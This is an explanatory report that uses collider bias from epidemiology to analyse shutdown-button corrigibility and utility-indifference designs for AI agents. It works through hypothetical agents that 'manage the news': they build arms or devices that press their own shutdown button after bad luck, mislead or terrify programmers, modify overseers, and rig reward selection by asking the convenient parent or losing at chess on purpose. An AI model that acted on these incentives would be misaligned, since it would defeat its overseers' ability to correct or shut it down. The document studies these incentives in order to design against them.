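# Collider bias as a source of perverse incentives in agents uncertain about their utility

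## Agents unsure which utility function applies, and what a collider is

Two unrelated things can look related when an analyst keeps only some of the cases. Collider bias is the statistical error of reading that relation as the effect of one thing on the other. Epidemiologists encounter it in hospital records and in studies that patients drop out of. An artificial agent's objective can contain the same error. Suppose designers build an agent to serve one of several goals, and a later event, such as a button press, determines which. If the agent rates its actions by what happens in the cases where the event selects one particular goal, it can raise the rating by arranging for that goal to be selected when circumstances happen to be favorable. Papers on agent design call this "managing the news". Describing it as collider bias is largely this report's interpretation, and any worked numbers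 without a named source are also this report's own.

### Expected utility when the function is open

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. An action that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 3, so it is better than an action certain to yield 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is that one ought to maximise expected utility.

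Ordinarily, an agent has a fixed utility function and is unsure about the world. Designers can also make it unsure about its utility function, in two rather different ways. In one, the agent tries to serve a person whose wishes it only partly knows, and it treats the person reaching for the off switch as evidence about those wishes. Such an agent has a reason to obey a person who gives optimal instructions, but Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that it may ignore a less rational person, or ignore anyone if its starting beliefs are inaccurate.

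In the other arrangement, the event determines which utility function applies, whether or not it is evidence of anything. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the task of building such an agent safely the "switch problem". The agent should change functions when someone throws the switch, but should not want to interfere with the switch beforehand. The entry treats this as the simplest case of a wider problem. Any agent that learns complicated values from what it observes has a utility function that depends on its observations, and its designers would prefer that it not tamper with those observations.

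### The shutdown button

The usual example is a button that turns the agent off. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes the shutdown problem as building useful agents that do not resist shutdown, which is hard because staying on helps with almost any goal. The standard small model comes from *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). An agent is "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They wanted a toy model that would make the incentives easy to see, and did not expect anyone to use these techniques to install literal buttons on real agents.

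The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a₁.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, o. The observation shows whether they pressed, and it may carry other news as well.
3. The agent takes a second and last action, a₂.

The model has two utility functions. Normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down their own goals, and they want a shutdown button because that attempt may be wrong. Shutdown utility, U_S, rewards the agent for shutting down. The selection event S equals 1 if the button is pressed and 0 if it is not. The simplest way to combine the two functions is to apply U_N when S = 0 and U_S when S = 1.

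The agent works backwards. For each first action and each observation it finds the second action with the highest utility; call that A₂(a₁, o). It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility,

E[U ; a₁] = Σ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations and p(o ; a₁) is the probability of observing o after a₁. Say that a certain first action leaves a 20 per cent chance of a press. Without a press, the best remaining action earns 10 under U_N. After a press, shutting down earns 4 under U_S and carrying on earns 0, so the agent will shut down. The first action is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.

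Soares and colleagues ask five things of the combined function. In plain words:

1. After a press, the agent should have an incentive to shut down.
2. It should have no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It should have no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. When it builds other agents, or a successor to itself, it should have an incentive to do so only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
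5. Otherwise it should maximise U_N.

The model takes U_S as given, which Soares and colleagues admit is unrealistic. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its heavy machinery at once, and it might need days to take everything down safely.

The third requirement is the disputed one. Thorstad (2026) drops it from his version in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* because he does not assume it is wrong for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That seems fair for an agent that is in effect raising an alarm. The worry in the 2015 paper is about an agent that wants the button pressed for the payoff and might deliberately cause harm to get it pressed. Managing the news is mostly a breach of the third requirement, so this report keeps it.

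Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five. Eight years later, Carey and Everitt still found no algorithm that satisfied all of that paper's informal criteria for corrigibility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves exact corrigibility for a single step, but its design uses a ranked list of utility functions, with safety ahead of the task, rather than switching between two.

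### Causal diagrams

Causal diagrams help show what can go wrong in such an agent. A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop, because nothing causes itself, even indirectly. The diagram must also include every common cause of any two variables in it. A path is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way each arrow points.

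Whether two variables are associated in the data depends on the paths between them. A path is open if it can carry an association and blocked if it cannot. Whether it is open depends on the shape of its joints and on which variables the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at the cases where it has a given value. There are only three shapes of joint, and *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives medical examples of all three.

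In the **chain** smoking → heart disease → diuretic, smoking contributes to heart disease, and doctors give heart patients a diuretic. The path from smoking to the diuretic is open, so smokers are more likely to take the drug. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain blocks the path. If smoking affects the prescription in no other way, then among people with heart disease, knowing who smokes no longer helps to predict who takes the drug.

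Smoking is a **common cause** of carrying matches and lung cancer (carrying matches ← smoking → lung cancer). People who carry matches therefore get lung cancer more often, although matches do not harm the lungs. This path is also open, and conditioning on smoking blocks it. Among smokers alone, or among non-smokers alone, carrying matches does not predict lung cancer.

In the **collider** gene variant → heart disease ← smoking, both arrows point into heart disease. The variant and smoking are unrelated in the population, so the path between them starts out blocked. Among heart patients, though, someone without the variant is more likely to be a smoker than someone with it, because something must have caused the disease. Conditioning on a collider or on one of its consequences opens the path, so a study restricted to people who take the diuretic would have the same problem.

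A longer path is blocked if any one of its joints is blocked. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact rule, which goes back to Verma and Pearl in 1988. A set of conditioned variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or common cause on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. (A path also counts as blocked if one of its endpoints is in the set.) If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent. If some path is open, they are usually associated, though particular probabilities can make the effects cancel out.

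### Berkson's hospital

The best-known collider is hospital admission. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, warned that two diseases that are unrelated in the population can look related among inpatients when each affects the chance of admission. For example, suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, one person in five has diabetes and, independently, one in ten has inflammation of the gallbladder.

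| | People | Admission rate | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Diabetes only | 1,800 | 25% | 450 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 800 | 50% | 400 |
| Neither | 7,200 | 5% | 360 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,330 |

In the town, 10 per cent of diabetics have gallbladder disease (200 of 2,000), and so do 10 per cent of everyone else (800 of 8,000). Among inpatients, the figures are 21 per cent for diabetics (120 of 570) and 53 per cent for the others (400 of 760). The rates differ because patients without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, and gallbladder disease is a common one. A doctor who saw only inpatients might wrongly conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder disease.

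Among the people left at home, however, gallbladder disease is almost equally common in diabetics (5.6 per cent) and non-diabetics (5.5 per cent). The size of the bias can therefore depend heavily on which value of the collider the analyst conditions on.

Its direction can vary too. Epidemiologists often measure association with an odds ratio: the odds of one disease among people who have the other, divided by the odds among people who do not, so that 1 means no association. When two diseases are independent in the population, their odds ratio among inpatients depends only on the four admission rates:

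(rate for both × rate for neither) ÷ (rate for the first only × rate for the second only).

For the invented town, the ratio is (0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.25 × 0.50) = 0.24, a strong negative association. With admission rates of 50, 1, 5 and 10 per cent, in the same order, the ratio is exactly 1 and the bias disappears, because each disease then multiplies the chance of admission by the same factor whether or not the other is present. If having both diseases makes admission especially likely, the ratio rises above 1. Real data can also show a ratio above 1. The online notes *Collider bias* retell a case that Sackett published in 1979, in which diseases of the locomotor system and of the airways had an odds ratio of 4.06 among 257 inpatients and 1.06 among 2,783 people from the general population.

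### Conditioning and intervening

Looking only at inpatients is conditioning, which is different from intervening. To intervene on a variable is to set its value directly, cutting it off from its usual causes. This is written with do(), so do(S = 0) means making S equal 0 whatever would otherwise have decided it. In a diagram, an intervention deletes the arrows that point into the variable. *Causality, mediation and time* describes this as "surgery" that leaves the rest of the system as it was.

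Suppose the town's hospital admits all 10,000 people by decree, so diabetes and gallbladder disease no longer affect who is inside. Then 200 of the 2,000 diabetic inpatients have gallbladder disease, as do 800 of the 8,000 others, which is 10 per cent of each group. Intervening on admission therefore doesn't produce the false connection that conditioning on it did.

One can also intervene on one variable and then condition on another, and this combination is easy to misread. Suppose an intervention gave everyone in town diabetes without affecting their gallbladders, and the hospital kept the same admission rule. Of the 1,000 people with gallbladder disease, 60 per cent, or 600, would be admitted. Of the 9,000 without it, 25 per cent, or 2,250, would be admitted. Gallbladder patients would then make up 21 per cent of inpatients. If nobody had diabetes, the hospital would hold 500 people with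 gallbladder disease and 450 without, and the share would be 53 per cent.

Spreading diabetes would lower the share of hospital patients with gallbladder disease from 53 per cent to 21, because the wards would fill up with other patients. The town would still have 1,000 people with gallbladder disease, and the hospital would treat 100 more of them.

Nobody could work this out from the inpatient counts alone. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three frameworks for the subject, explains that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those needed for associations. In the invented town, the arrows represent the assumptions that each disease affects admission and neither affects the other.

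### The diagram for the agent

Four variables describe the agent's situation: its first action (A), the selection event (S), utility (U) and luck (L). Luck covers any fact that affects U but is not affected by A. It could be the weather, the state of a market, or the coin toss that Soares and colleagues let their agent link to the button with a small mechanical arm.

```
A (action) ───► S (selection event) ◄─── L (luck) ───► U (utility)
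```

An arrow runs from A to S because the agent's action can affect whether the button is pressed, or in what circumstances. An arrow runs from L to S because a press may depend on how things turn out. For example, programmers might press the button after a bad result. No arrow points into A because the agent chooses its action freely.

U stands for what one given function awards, usually U_N. The combined utility also depends on S, because S determines which function applies, so strictly there should be an arrow from S to U. But this arrow makes no difference for an agent that looks only at the cases with S = 0, because the route from A through S to U is a chain, and conditioning on S blocks it. If the action also directly affects utility, the diagram needs an arrow from A to U as well.

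Carey and Everitt had already drawn the shutdown problem as a causal diagram, with a path from the AI system's first decision through the human's request, the system's second decision and the shutdown to the human's utility. Their S is the shutdown itself, which suits their question of whether the system obeys and whether the human gives the right instruction. The diagram above ends at the button press and includes luck as an additional variable.

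The path from the action A to the utility U has a collider at S and a common cause, L, of S and U. Without conditioning, S blocks the path, and the action is unrelated to utility. Conditioning on S = 0 opens the path, so E[U | S = 0] can vary with the action even though no action affects U. Intervening with do(S = 0) deletes both arrows into S and leaves no path from A to U.

Hernán and colleagues discuss a study with nearly the same structure, but with one extra step between luck and selection. Patients with HIV receive a therapy that, by assumption, does nothing to prevent AIDS. Some drop out because of its side effects. Others drop out because a badly weakened immune system gives them symptoms, and these patients are also the most likely to develop AIDS. A treated patient who stays despite the side effects is then less likely to have a weak immune system than an untreated patient who stays,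 so the therapy appears to prevent AIDS among the patients who remain.

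## How compensating an agent for shutdown rewards it for arranging its luck

An agent that considers only the cases with S = 0 is an unintended result of a design called utility indifference. This design gives the agent compensating utility when someone presses the button, so that it expects the same utility either way. The compensation replaces a fixed reward for shutting down, which is nearly always too small or too large.

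### A fixed reward for shutting down

In the earlier example, the agent's first action is worth 8.8, given a 20 per cent chance that the programmers press the button, a value of 10 for carrying on and a value of 4 for shutting down. Suppose the agent can also mislead the programmers so that they never press it, but doing so lowers U_N by 1. This option is worth 9, which is more than 8.8, so the agent misleads them.

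A larger reward for shutting down removes that incentive. If the reward is c, the first action is worth 8 + 0.2c, which is more than 9 once c is above 5. But the reward can also be too large. Suppose the agent can do something alarming, again at a cost of 1, that raises the chance of a press to 90 per cent. That action is worth 0.9 + 0.9c, and it becomes the best option once c is above about 10.1. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form.

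Rewards between 5 and 10.1 are safe here only because manipulation carries a penalty. As the penalty shrinks, the safe range narrows towards exactly 10, which is what the agent would have earned without a press.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates this with an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until the public turns against petrol cars and presses a button, after which it loses 2 for each one. It can also build electric cars, and in any time step it can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later button press. Holtman varied what an electric car earns after the press. At 0.5, 1 and 1.5 the agent lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5, 3 and 3.5 it lobbied to bring it forward. It refrained from lobbying only at 2, where electric cars after the press earned as much as petrol cars before it.

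The trouble probably goes beyond these small models. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves three theorems about agents that satisfy a few harmless-looking conditions. The theorems suggest that such agents will often interfere with the button, either to get it pressed or to keep people from pressing it, and will give up something they value to do so. Some philosophers would accept a somewhat high reward for shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes agents that aim at their own shutdown, partly because such an agent would push an off-button within its reach, and argues that the risk that it would manipulate people is not so serious.

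Even a perfectly balanced reward does not stay balanced. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that every setback lowers what the agent can expect from carrying on, which makes shutdown the better deal. The online essay *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility* gives an example set in a casino. An attendant tosses a coin, hides it under a cloth, and puts $100 in a blue box if it landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A red box holds $50. The gambler gets the red box if anyone presses a button and the blue box otherwise. While the cloth is on, both boxes are worth $50 on average. Once the attendant lifts the cloth, the gambler wants the button pressed if the coin shows tails, and wants to keep anyone from pressing it if the coin shows heads.

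That game is flawed because the $50 stays the same whatever the news is. A better scheme would recalculate the payment as the agent's prospects change.

### Paying the agent the difference

Soares and colleagues adapted such a scheme from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors. If nobody presses, the agent receives U_N. If somebody presses, it receives U_S plus a compensation that depends on its first action:

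f(a₁) = E[U_N | S = 0; a₁] − E[U_S | S = 1; a₁].

The first term is a bonus that makes up for the normal utility the agent would have expected without a press. The second is a penalty that takes away whatever it expects to gain from shutting down. What the agent maximises then follows in three steps:

1. In the cases without a press, it expects E[U_N | S = 0; a₁].
2. In the cases with a press, it expects E[U_S | S = 1; a₁] from shutting down, plus f(a₁). The penalty in f(a₁) cancels the shutdown utility and leaves E[U_N | S = 0; a₁] again.
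3. Its overall expected utility is P(S = 0) times that quantity plus P(S = 1) times the same quantity. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the total is

E[U ; a₁] = E[U_N | S = 0; a₁].

Designers can calculate f even though it depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. By the time the agent chooses its second action, f is a constant, and adding a constant to every option does not change which one is best. The agent will therefore take whichever second action is best under U_S, so designers can work out that action first and then calculate f.

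In the running example, the ordinary first action now scores 10. Misleading or alarming the programmers scores only 9, so the agent has no incentive to do either. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any amount of E[U_N | S = 0] to change the probability of a press. They also describe the agent, before it sees the button, as acting exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press it.

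In the casino version, the gambler splits $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the gambler keeps. The attendant promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one. The gambler should then put all $100 in the red box, as if the toss were certain to select it.

That way of choosing also has a flaw unrelated to luck. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery and can gain 0.1 units of U_N by leaving out the code that stops the machines safely. If the shutdown button were pressed, the machines would keep running, and U_S would fall from 4 to −1,000. The penalty term falls by the same 1,004, so the compensation offsets the whole loss and the agent leaves out the code. It therefore fails the fourth requirement, that the systems it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues expect this flaw to be harder to fix than the one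 involving luck.

The formula also needs some chance that nobody presses the button, since otherwise there are no cases with S = 0 to average over. Holtman's simulated agent could often foresee a press with certainty, which left the term undefined. When the simulator set it to zero, the agent went back to lobbying for delay.

### The coin and the arm

The compensation equalises the two cases but does not stop the agent from influencing which outcomes fall into each case. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin that is worth 10 under U_N if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

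Suppose the programmers also press 10 per cent of the time for reasons of their own, whichever way the coin lands.

| | Heads, no press | Heads, press | Tails, no press | Tails, press | Heads among cases without a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Build the arm | 45% | 5% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

If the agent watches, half of the cases without a press are heads, so watching scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, every case without a press is heads, so building it scores 10 and the agent chooses to build.

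The coin lands heads half the time in both rows, so the extra 5 units come from the compensation. If shutting down is worth 4, an agent that watches receives 5 − 4 = 1 in compensation after a press, and one that builds the arm receives 10 − 4 = 6. When the coin lands tails and the arm comes down, the agent gets a total of 4 + 6 = 10, the same as if the coin had landed heads.

In the causal diagram, building the arm is the action A, the coin is luck L, and the button is the collider S. The arm and the coin are independent, but they become dependent when the agent looks only at the cases without a press, just as the two diseases in the invented town did when a doctor looked only at inpatients. If someone disconnected the button and fixed it at "not pressed", the arm would make no difference and both actions would score 5.

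Soares and colleagues describe the agent as "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. They write that it acts as if committing to press the button after bad news "prevents the bad news from happening".

Holtman reproduced the example in the car factory. The simulated agent could build the arm and gamble one time step's output. If it won, it produced 20 cars instead of the usual 10, and if it lost, it produced none and the arm pressed the button. Without compensation, the agent gambled only when the chance of winning was 0.7, the highest value Holtman tried. With the 2015 compensation, it gambled at every value, down to 0.3, where the gamble yields an average of 6 cars instead of a guaranteed 10.

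### The size of the error

The error in the agent's score for an action is the gap between that score and the true value, E[U_N], which is the average over all cases, with or without a press. In the cases with a press, U_N has to mean what the agent would have earned by carrying on. Otherwise the average would also include the output lost by shutting down, which the designers want the agent to ignore.

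Let 1[S = 0] be a variable that equals 1 when nobody presses and 0 when somebody does. Averaging U_N over the cases without a press means adding it up over those cases and dividing by their probability:

E[U_N | S = 0] = E[U_N · 1[S = 0]] / P(S = 0).

The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Here it is

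Cov(U_N, 1[S = 0]) = E[U_N · 1[S = 0]] − E[U_N] · P(S = 0).

Dividing this by P(S = 0) and using the first equation gives the error:

E[U_N | S = 0] − E[U_N] = Cov(U_N, 1[S = 0]) / P(S = 0).

Each average is conditional on the first action. For the arm, E[U_N · 1[S = 0]] is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and P(S = 0) is 0.45. The covariance is therefore 4.5 − 5 × 0.45 = 2.25, and dividing it by 0.45 gives an error of 5, as expected. For watching, the covariance and the error are both zero.

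The agent does not need an arm to inflate its score. Suppose the programmers see how the coin landed and press the button with probability 0.1 after heads and 0.5 after tails, which is a reasonable way to supervise. They leave it unpressed in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70 per cent of cases. The covariance is 4.5 − 5 × 0.7 = 1 and the error is 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43, so the agent scores its prospects at about 6.43, although the coin is worth 5.

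If the programmers instead pressed 30 per cent of the time without looking, the total chance of a press would be the same, but the score would be 5. An agent that could choose its programmers would therefore give up to 1.43 units in every outcome to have ones who react to bad results. This is consistent with the theorem that the agent will sacrifice nothing to change the probability of a press, because the theorem measures losses in E[U_N | S = 0], which the agent inflates by making presses follow bad luck.

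There is a limit to the inflation. No correlation exceeds 1, so the covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of 1[S = 0] is √(P(S = 0) · P(S = 1)). Dividing by P(S = 0) gives

error ≤ (standard deviation of U_N) × √(P(S = 1) / P(S = 0)).

The agent can thus raise the ceiling by taking on riskier prospects, or by making it rarer for the button to stay unpressed.

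### The lottery ticket

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 unit and pays a million with a probability of one in ten million, so that buying it loses 0.9 on average. The agent buys the ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The button goes unpressed only if the agent wins, so the plan scores 999,999, and the agent would choose it over a guaranteed 900,000. In practice, the ticket would almost always lose and the device would press the button.

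The standard deviation of the ticket's payoff is about 316. The button stays unpressed only one time in ten million, so the square root in the formula is about 3,162. Multiplying the standard deviation by this square root gives an error of about a million.

Agent designers call a button used in this way an "infinite improbability drive", because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen. Arbital describes a milder version in which the agent gives the two utility functions fixed weights, 75 per cent for the normal one and 25 per cent for the shutdown one. If an asteroid is 99 per cent likely to hit the Earth, this agent gains by committing to press the button only if the asteroid strikes. It then acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25 per cent. Under the 2015 compensation, it would act as if it had cut the chance to zero. Armstrong's own proposal, which relies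 on a rare random event outside the agent's control, seems to prevent this but still leads the agent to make bad bets.

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treat making an agent ignore a possibility as a useful tool, which they call "effective disbelief". They consider an agent whose reward is the same constant whenever a coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet would not reduce its reward, and so behaves exactly as if it believed heads were impossible. Their proof covers only events whose probability the agent cannot affect, so it does not apply to the lottery player, whose device determines when the button goes down.

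### Suppressing some presses and provoking others

The error can also be negative, and the agent then gains by removing it. If someone else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the button goes unpressed only on tails, so the agent's prospects score 0. Removing the arm raises the score back to 5.

This matters because a very high score under U_N may be a sign that U_N is wrong. Suppose an agent's plan has a 10 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100 under U_N and otherwise yields 5. The first outcome would horrify the programmers, who would always press the shutdown button in response, so the plan scores 5. If the agent could stop them from reacting, the button would go unpressed in the case it was meant for, and the plan's score would rise to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. Soares and colleagues note that such an agent has an incentive to modify the programmers themselves.

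An agent that cannot reach its shutdown button can still make people press it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an agent that terrifies its user whenever it has a setback, so that the button presses coincide with the setbacks. Soares and colleagues likewise warn that an agent may commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointing result.

In the coin example, suppose the agent sets up a machine that does damage worth −20 under U_N if the coin lands tails. People press with probability 0.9 after the damage and 0.1 otherwise. The coin lands heads and nobody presses in 45 per cent of all cases, and it lands tails and nobody presses in 5 per cent, so 90 per cent of the cases without a press are heads. The plan therefore scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, which beats the 5 for watching, but its true value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5. The more reliably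 people respond to the damage, the less of it the agent counts. If they always pressed after the damage, the plan would score 10 however bad the damage was.

The agent has to commit itself before the toss. Once it knows that the coin has landed tails, and the compensation takes this into account, all the remaining cases are tails and doing damage no longer improves its score. In the casino with the fixed $50, by contrast, the gambler had no reason to interfere until the cloth came off. Thorstad's reason for letting agents encourage their own shutdown does not apply here, because this agent arranges the damage to bring about the press.

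### Selection that the agent controls

An agent can choose among selection rules, and the score it uses to choose includes the error that selection introduces. Epidemiologists usually have to work with whatever selection has already occurred, as Berkson did with hospital patients. The agent is more like a hospital director who decides whom to admit and whose pay depends on the share of inpatients who recover.

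For example, suppose U_N is the number rolled on a die, which averages 3.5, and the agent can build a device that presses the button after whichever numbers it chooses.

| Numbers that trigger a press | Chance of no press | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 in 6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 in 6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 in 6 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 in 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 4 | 2 in 6 | 5.5 | 2 |
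| 1 to 5 | 1 in 6 | 6 | 2.5 |

Each additional number that triggers the button raises the agent's score, so the agent has the button pressed after every roll except a six. It also prefers gambles, because a certain outcome leaves no variation in luck to select on. Offered a guaranteed 5 instead of the die, an agent without the device would take the 5, but an agent with it would roll the die and trigger its own shutdown five times out of six.

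## Changing how often an objective is selected, and changing in which worlds

A simpler design drops the compensation and returns to the plain combination of U_N and U_S. The agent then accounts for cases where people press the button, so it no longer treats a lottery win as certain. But it can still gain by changing how often, or in what circumstances, people press the button.

The combined utility is

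U = 1[S = 0] · U_N + 1[S = 1] · U_S.

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the two halves average to

E[1[S = 0] · U_N] = P(S = 0) · E[U_N] + Cov(1[S = 0], U_N)

E[1[S = 1] · U_S] = P(S = 1) · E[U_S] + Cov(1[S = 1], U_S).

Whenever 1[S = 0] goes up by one, 1[S = 1] goes down by one, so the second covariance equals −Cov(1[S = 0], U_S). Adding the two lines gives

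E[U] = P(S = 0) · E[U_N] + P(S = 1) · E[U_S] + Cov(1[S = 0], U_N − U_S).

All these quantities depend on the agent's first action. In a case with a press, U_N stands for what the agent would have earned by carrying on, and in a case without one, U_S stands for what it would have earned by shutting down.

The terms with probabilities reward the agent for making the more generous function apply more often. In the earlier example, carrying on was worth 10 and shutting down 4, so the agent gained 0.06 for each percentage point it took off the chance of a press, which is why it misled its programmers.

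The covariance is positive when U_N tends to apply in the worlds where it is higher than U_S. An agent can therefore raise it by sorting worlds between the two objectives, without changing the chance of a press. Collider bias enters through this term, because the action and luck jointly determine S. The covariance is no longer divided by P(S = 0), as it was in the 2015 compensation, and sorting can at best give the agent the higher of U_N and U_S in every world. If shutting down is worth 0, the lottery ticket with its device now scores about 0.1 instead of 999,999.

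### Wristbands for everyone

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the incentive to change how often an objective is selected with a robot at a concert venue that may serve alcohol only to adults. The robot first works at the door, where it can give an attendee a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification. Later it serves drinks at the bar. Half of the attendees are adults, and when the robot guesses from looks whether someone is an adult, it is right two-thirds of the time. Human staff check 1 per cent of attendees after they pass the door and correct any wrong decision.

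The robot loses 1 each time it asks for identification and 1 each time staff correct it. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. The designers want it to give wristbands to people who look adult. Staff would then correct it in 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300 of cases, and half of the attendees would have wristbands at the bar, so its expected reward would be 1/2 − 1/300 ≈ 0.50.

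If the robot instead gives everyone a wristband, staff correct it in 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200 of cases, and everyone else can buy a drink. The expected reward is then 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

The wristband is the selection event. It determines whether the robot can earn 1 by serving a drink or does best to serve nothing and earn 0. Those amounts are the same for every attendee, so the covariance is zero and the whole gain comes from frequency. More checks would help only if staff checked over three-quarters of attendees, because only then would the robot go back to judging by looks.

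The online post *rigging is a form of wireheading* ("wireheading" means taking control of one's own reward) gives a similar example. A bot earns a reward for admitting people to the secret parts of a forum if they know the password, so it gains by telling them the password before asking for it. The post attributes the problem to a causal arrow from the AI to the thing it is supposed to be learning about.

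### Asking a parent about a career

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that would rule out such behavior. It studies agents that act on a reward function, which here serves as the utility function, while still learning it.

A selection process is **unriggable** if, from any point onwards, the agent's policy doesn't affect the expected probability that each function is selected. The agent may still learn which function applies. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, illustrates this with a coin that has already landed and whose face determines the agent's goal. Looking at the coin tells the agent its goal, but the agent is equally likely to see heads or tails, so the expected probability of each goal stays at one half. Turning the coin to heads raises the probability of the heads goal to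 1.

A selection process is **uninfluenceable** if a fixed rule assigns each possible world a function, or fixed odds on the functions, and the agent learns about its goal only by learning which world it is in. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an online post with an earlier version of the definition, describes this as being unriggable in all background information about the universe. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

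The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in, so it gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. The child's incentives depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's beliefs | Expected reward, asking mother | Expected reward, asking father | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
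| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", with equal chances | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent even chance | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

The independent answers are influenceable because the parents disagree in some worlds. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child should become a banker if it asks the mother and a doctor if it asks the father. No rule based only on the world can give both results.

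A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up in. Under the banker function, asking her gives 9 instead of 10, and under the doctor function it gives 0 instead of 1. A child who is sure that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" still asks her, because 9 under the banker function is more than 1 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss under all its possible functions, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the functions makes the best policy accept such a loss.

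A designer can easily build a riggable process by accident. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it picks a guard at random and takes the answer as final, it may learn the wrong thing, but it cannot steer the result. It can steer the result under a seemingly more careful process, in which it first finds out which guard is truthful and then asks that one. If the AI suspects that the truthful guard will say "cake", and death is easier to bring about, it gains by putting off the question or by forcing the guard to answer "death".

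### The same odds in different worlds

Unriggability does not constrain the covariance. Let U_N equal 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and let U_S always equal 5. The agent can leave the button to someone who presses it or not depending on a second, independent coin, or it can build an arm that presses the button if the first coin lands tails. It has to choose before either coin lands.

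| | Heads, no press | Heads, press | Tails, no press | Tails, press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second coin decides | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5 |
| Arm presses on tails | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 7.5 |

The chance of a press is one half in both rows, so the process is unriggable. E[U_N] and E[U_S] are also 5 in both rows. The extra 2.5 comes entirely from covariance, because the arm makes U_N apply exactly when it equals 10 and replaces it with U_S when U_N would have been 0.

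Armstrong and colleagues give an example of this in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Normally the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it earns 1 if the opponent wins. Each function still has an even chance of being selected, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

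Suppose the agent wins half its games when it tries to win, loses all of them when it tries to lose, and never draws. Its expected utility is 0.5 without the swap and 1 with it. Either function averages 0.75 over both sides of the board, since the agent can get 0.5 when it has to win and 1 when it has to lose. The covariance is −0.25 without the swap and +0.25 with it.

### When selection depends only on background facts

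Uninfluenceability does exclude the arm, provided the results of both coin tosses are background facts. In the world where the first coin lands heads and the second calls for a press, if the decision is left to the second coin, someone presses and U_S applies. If the agent has built the arm, nobody presses and U_N applies. The utility function therefore depends on the agent's choice as well as on the world, which uninfluenceability forbids.

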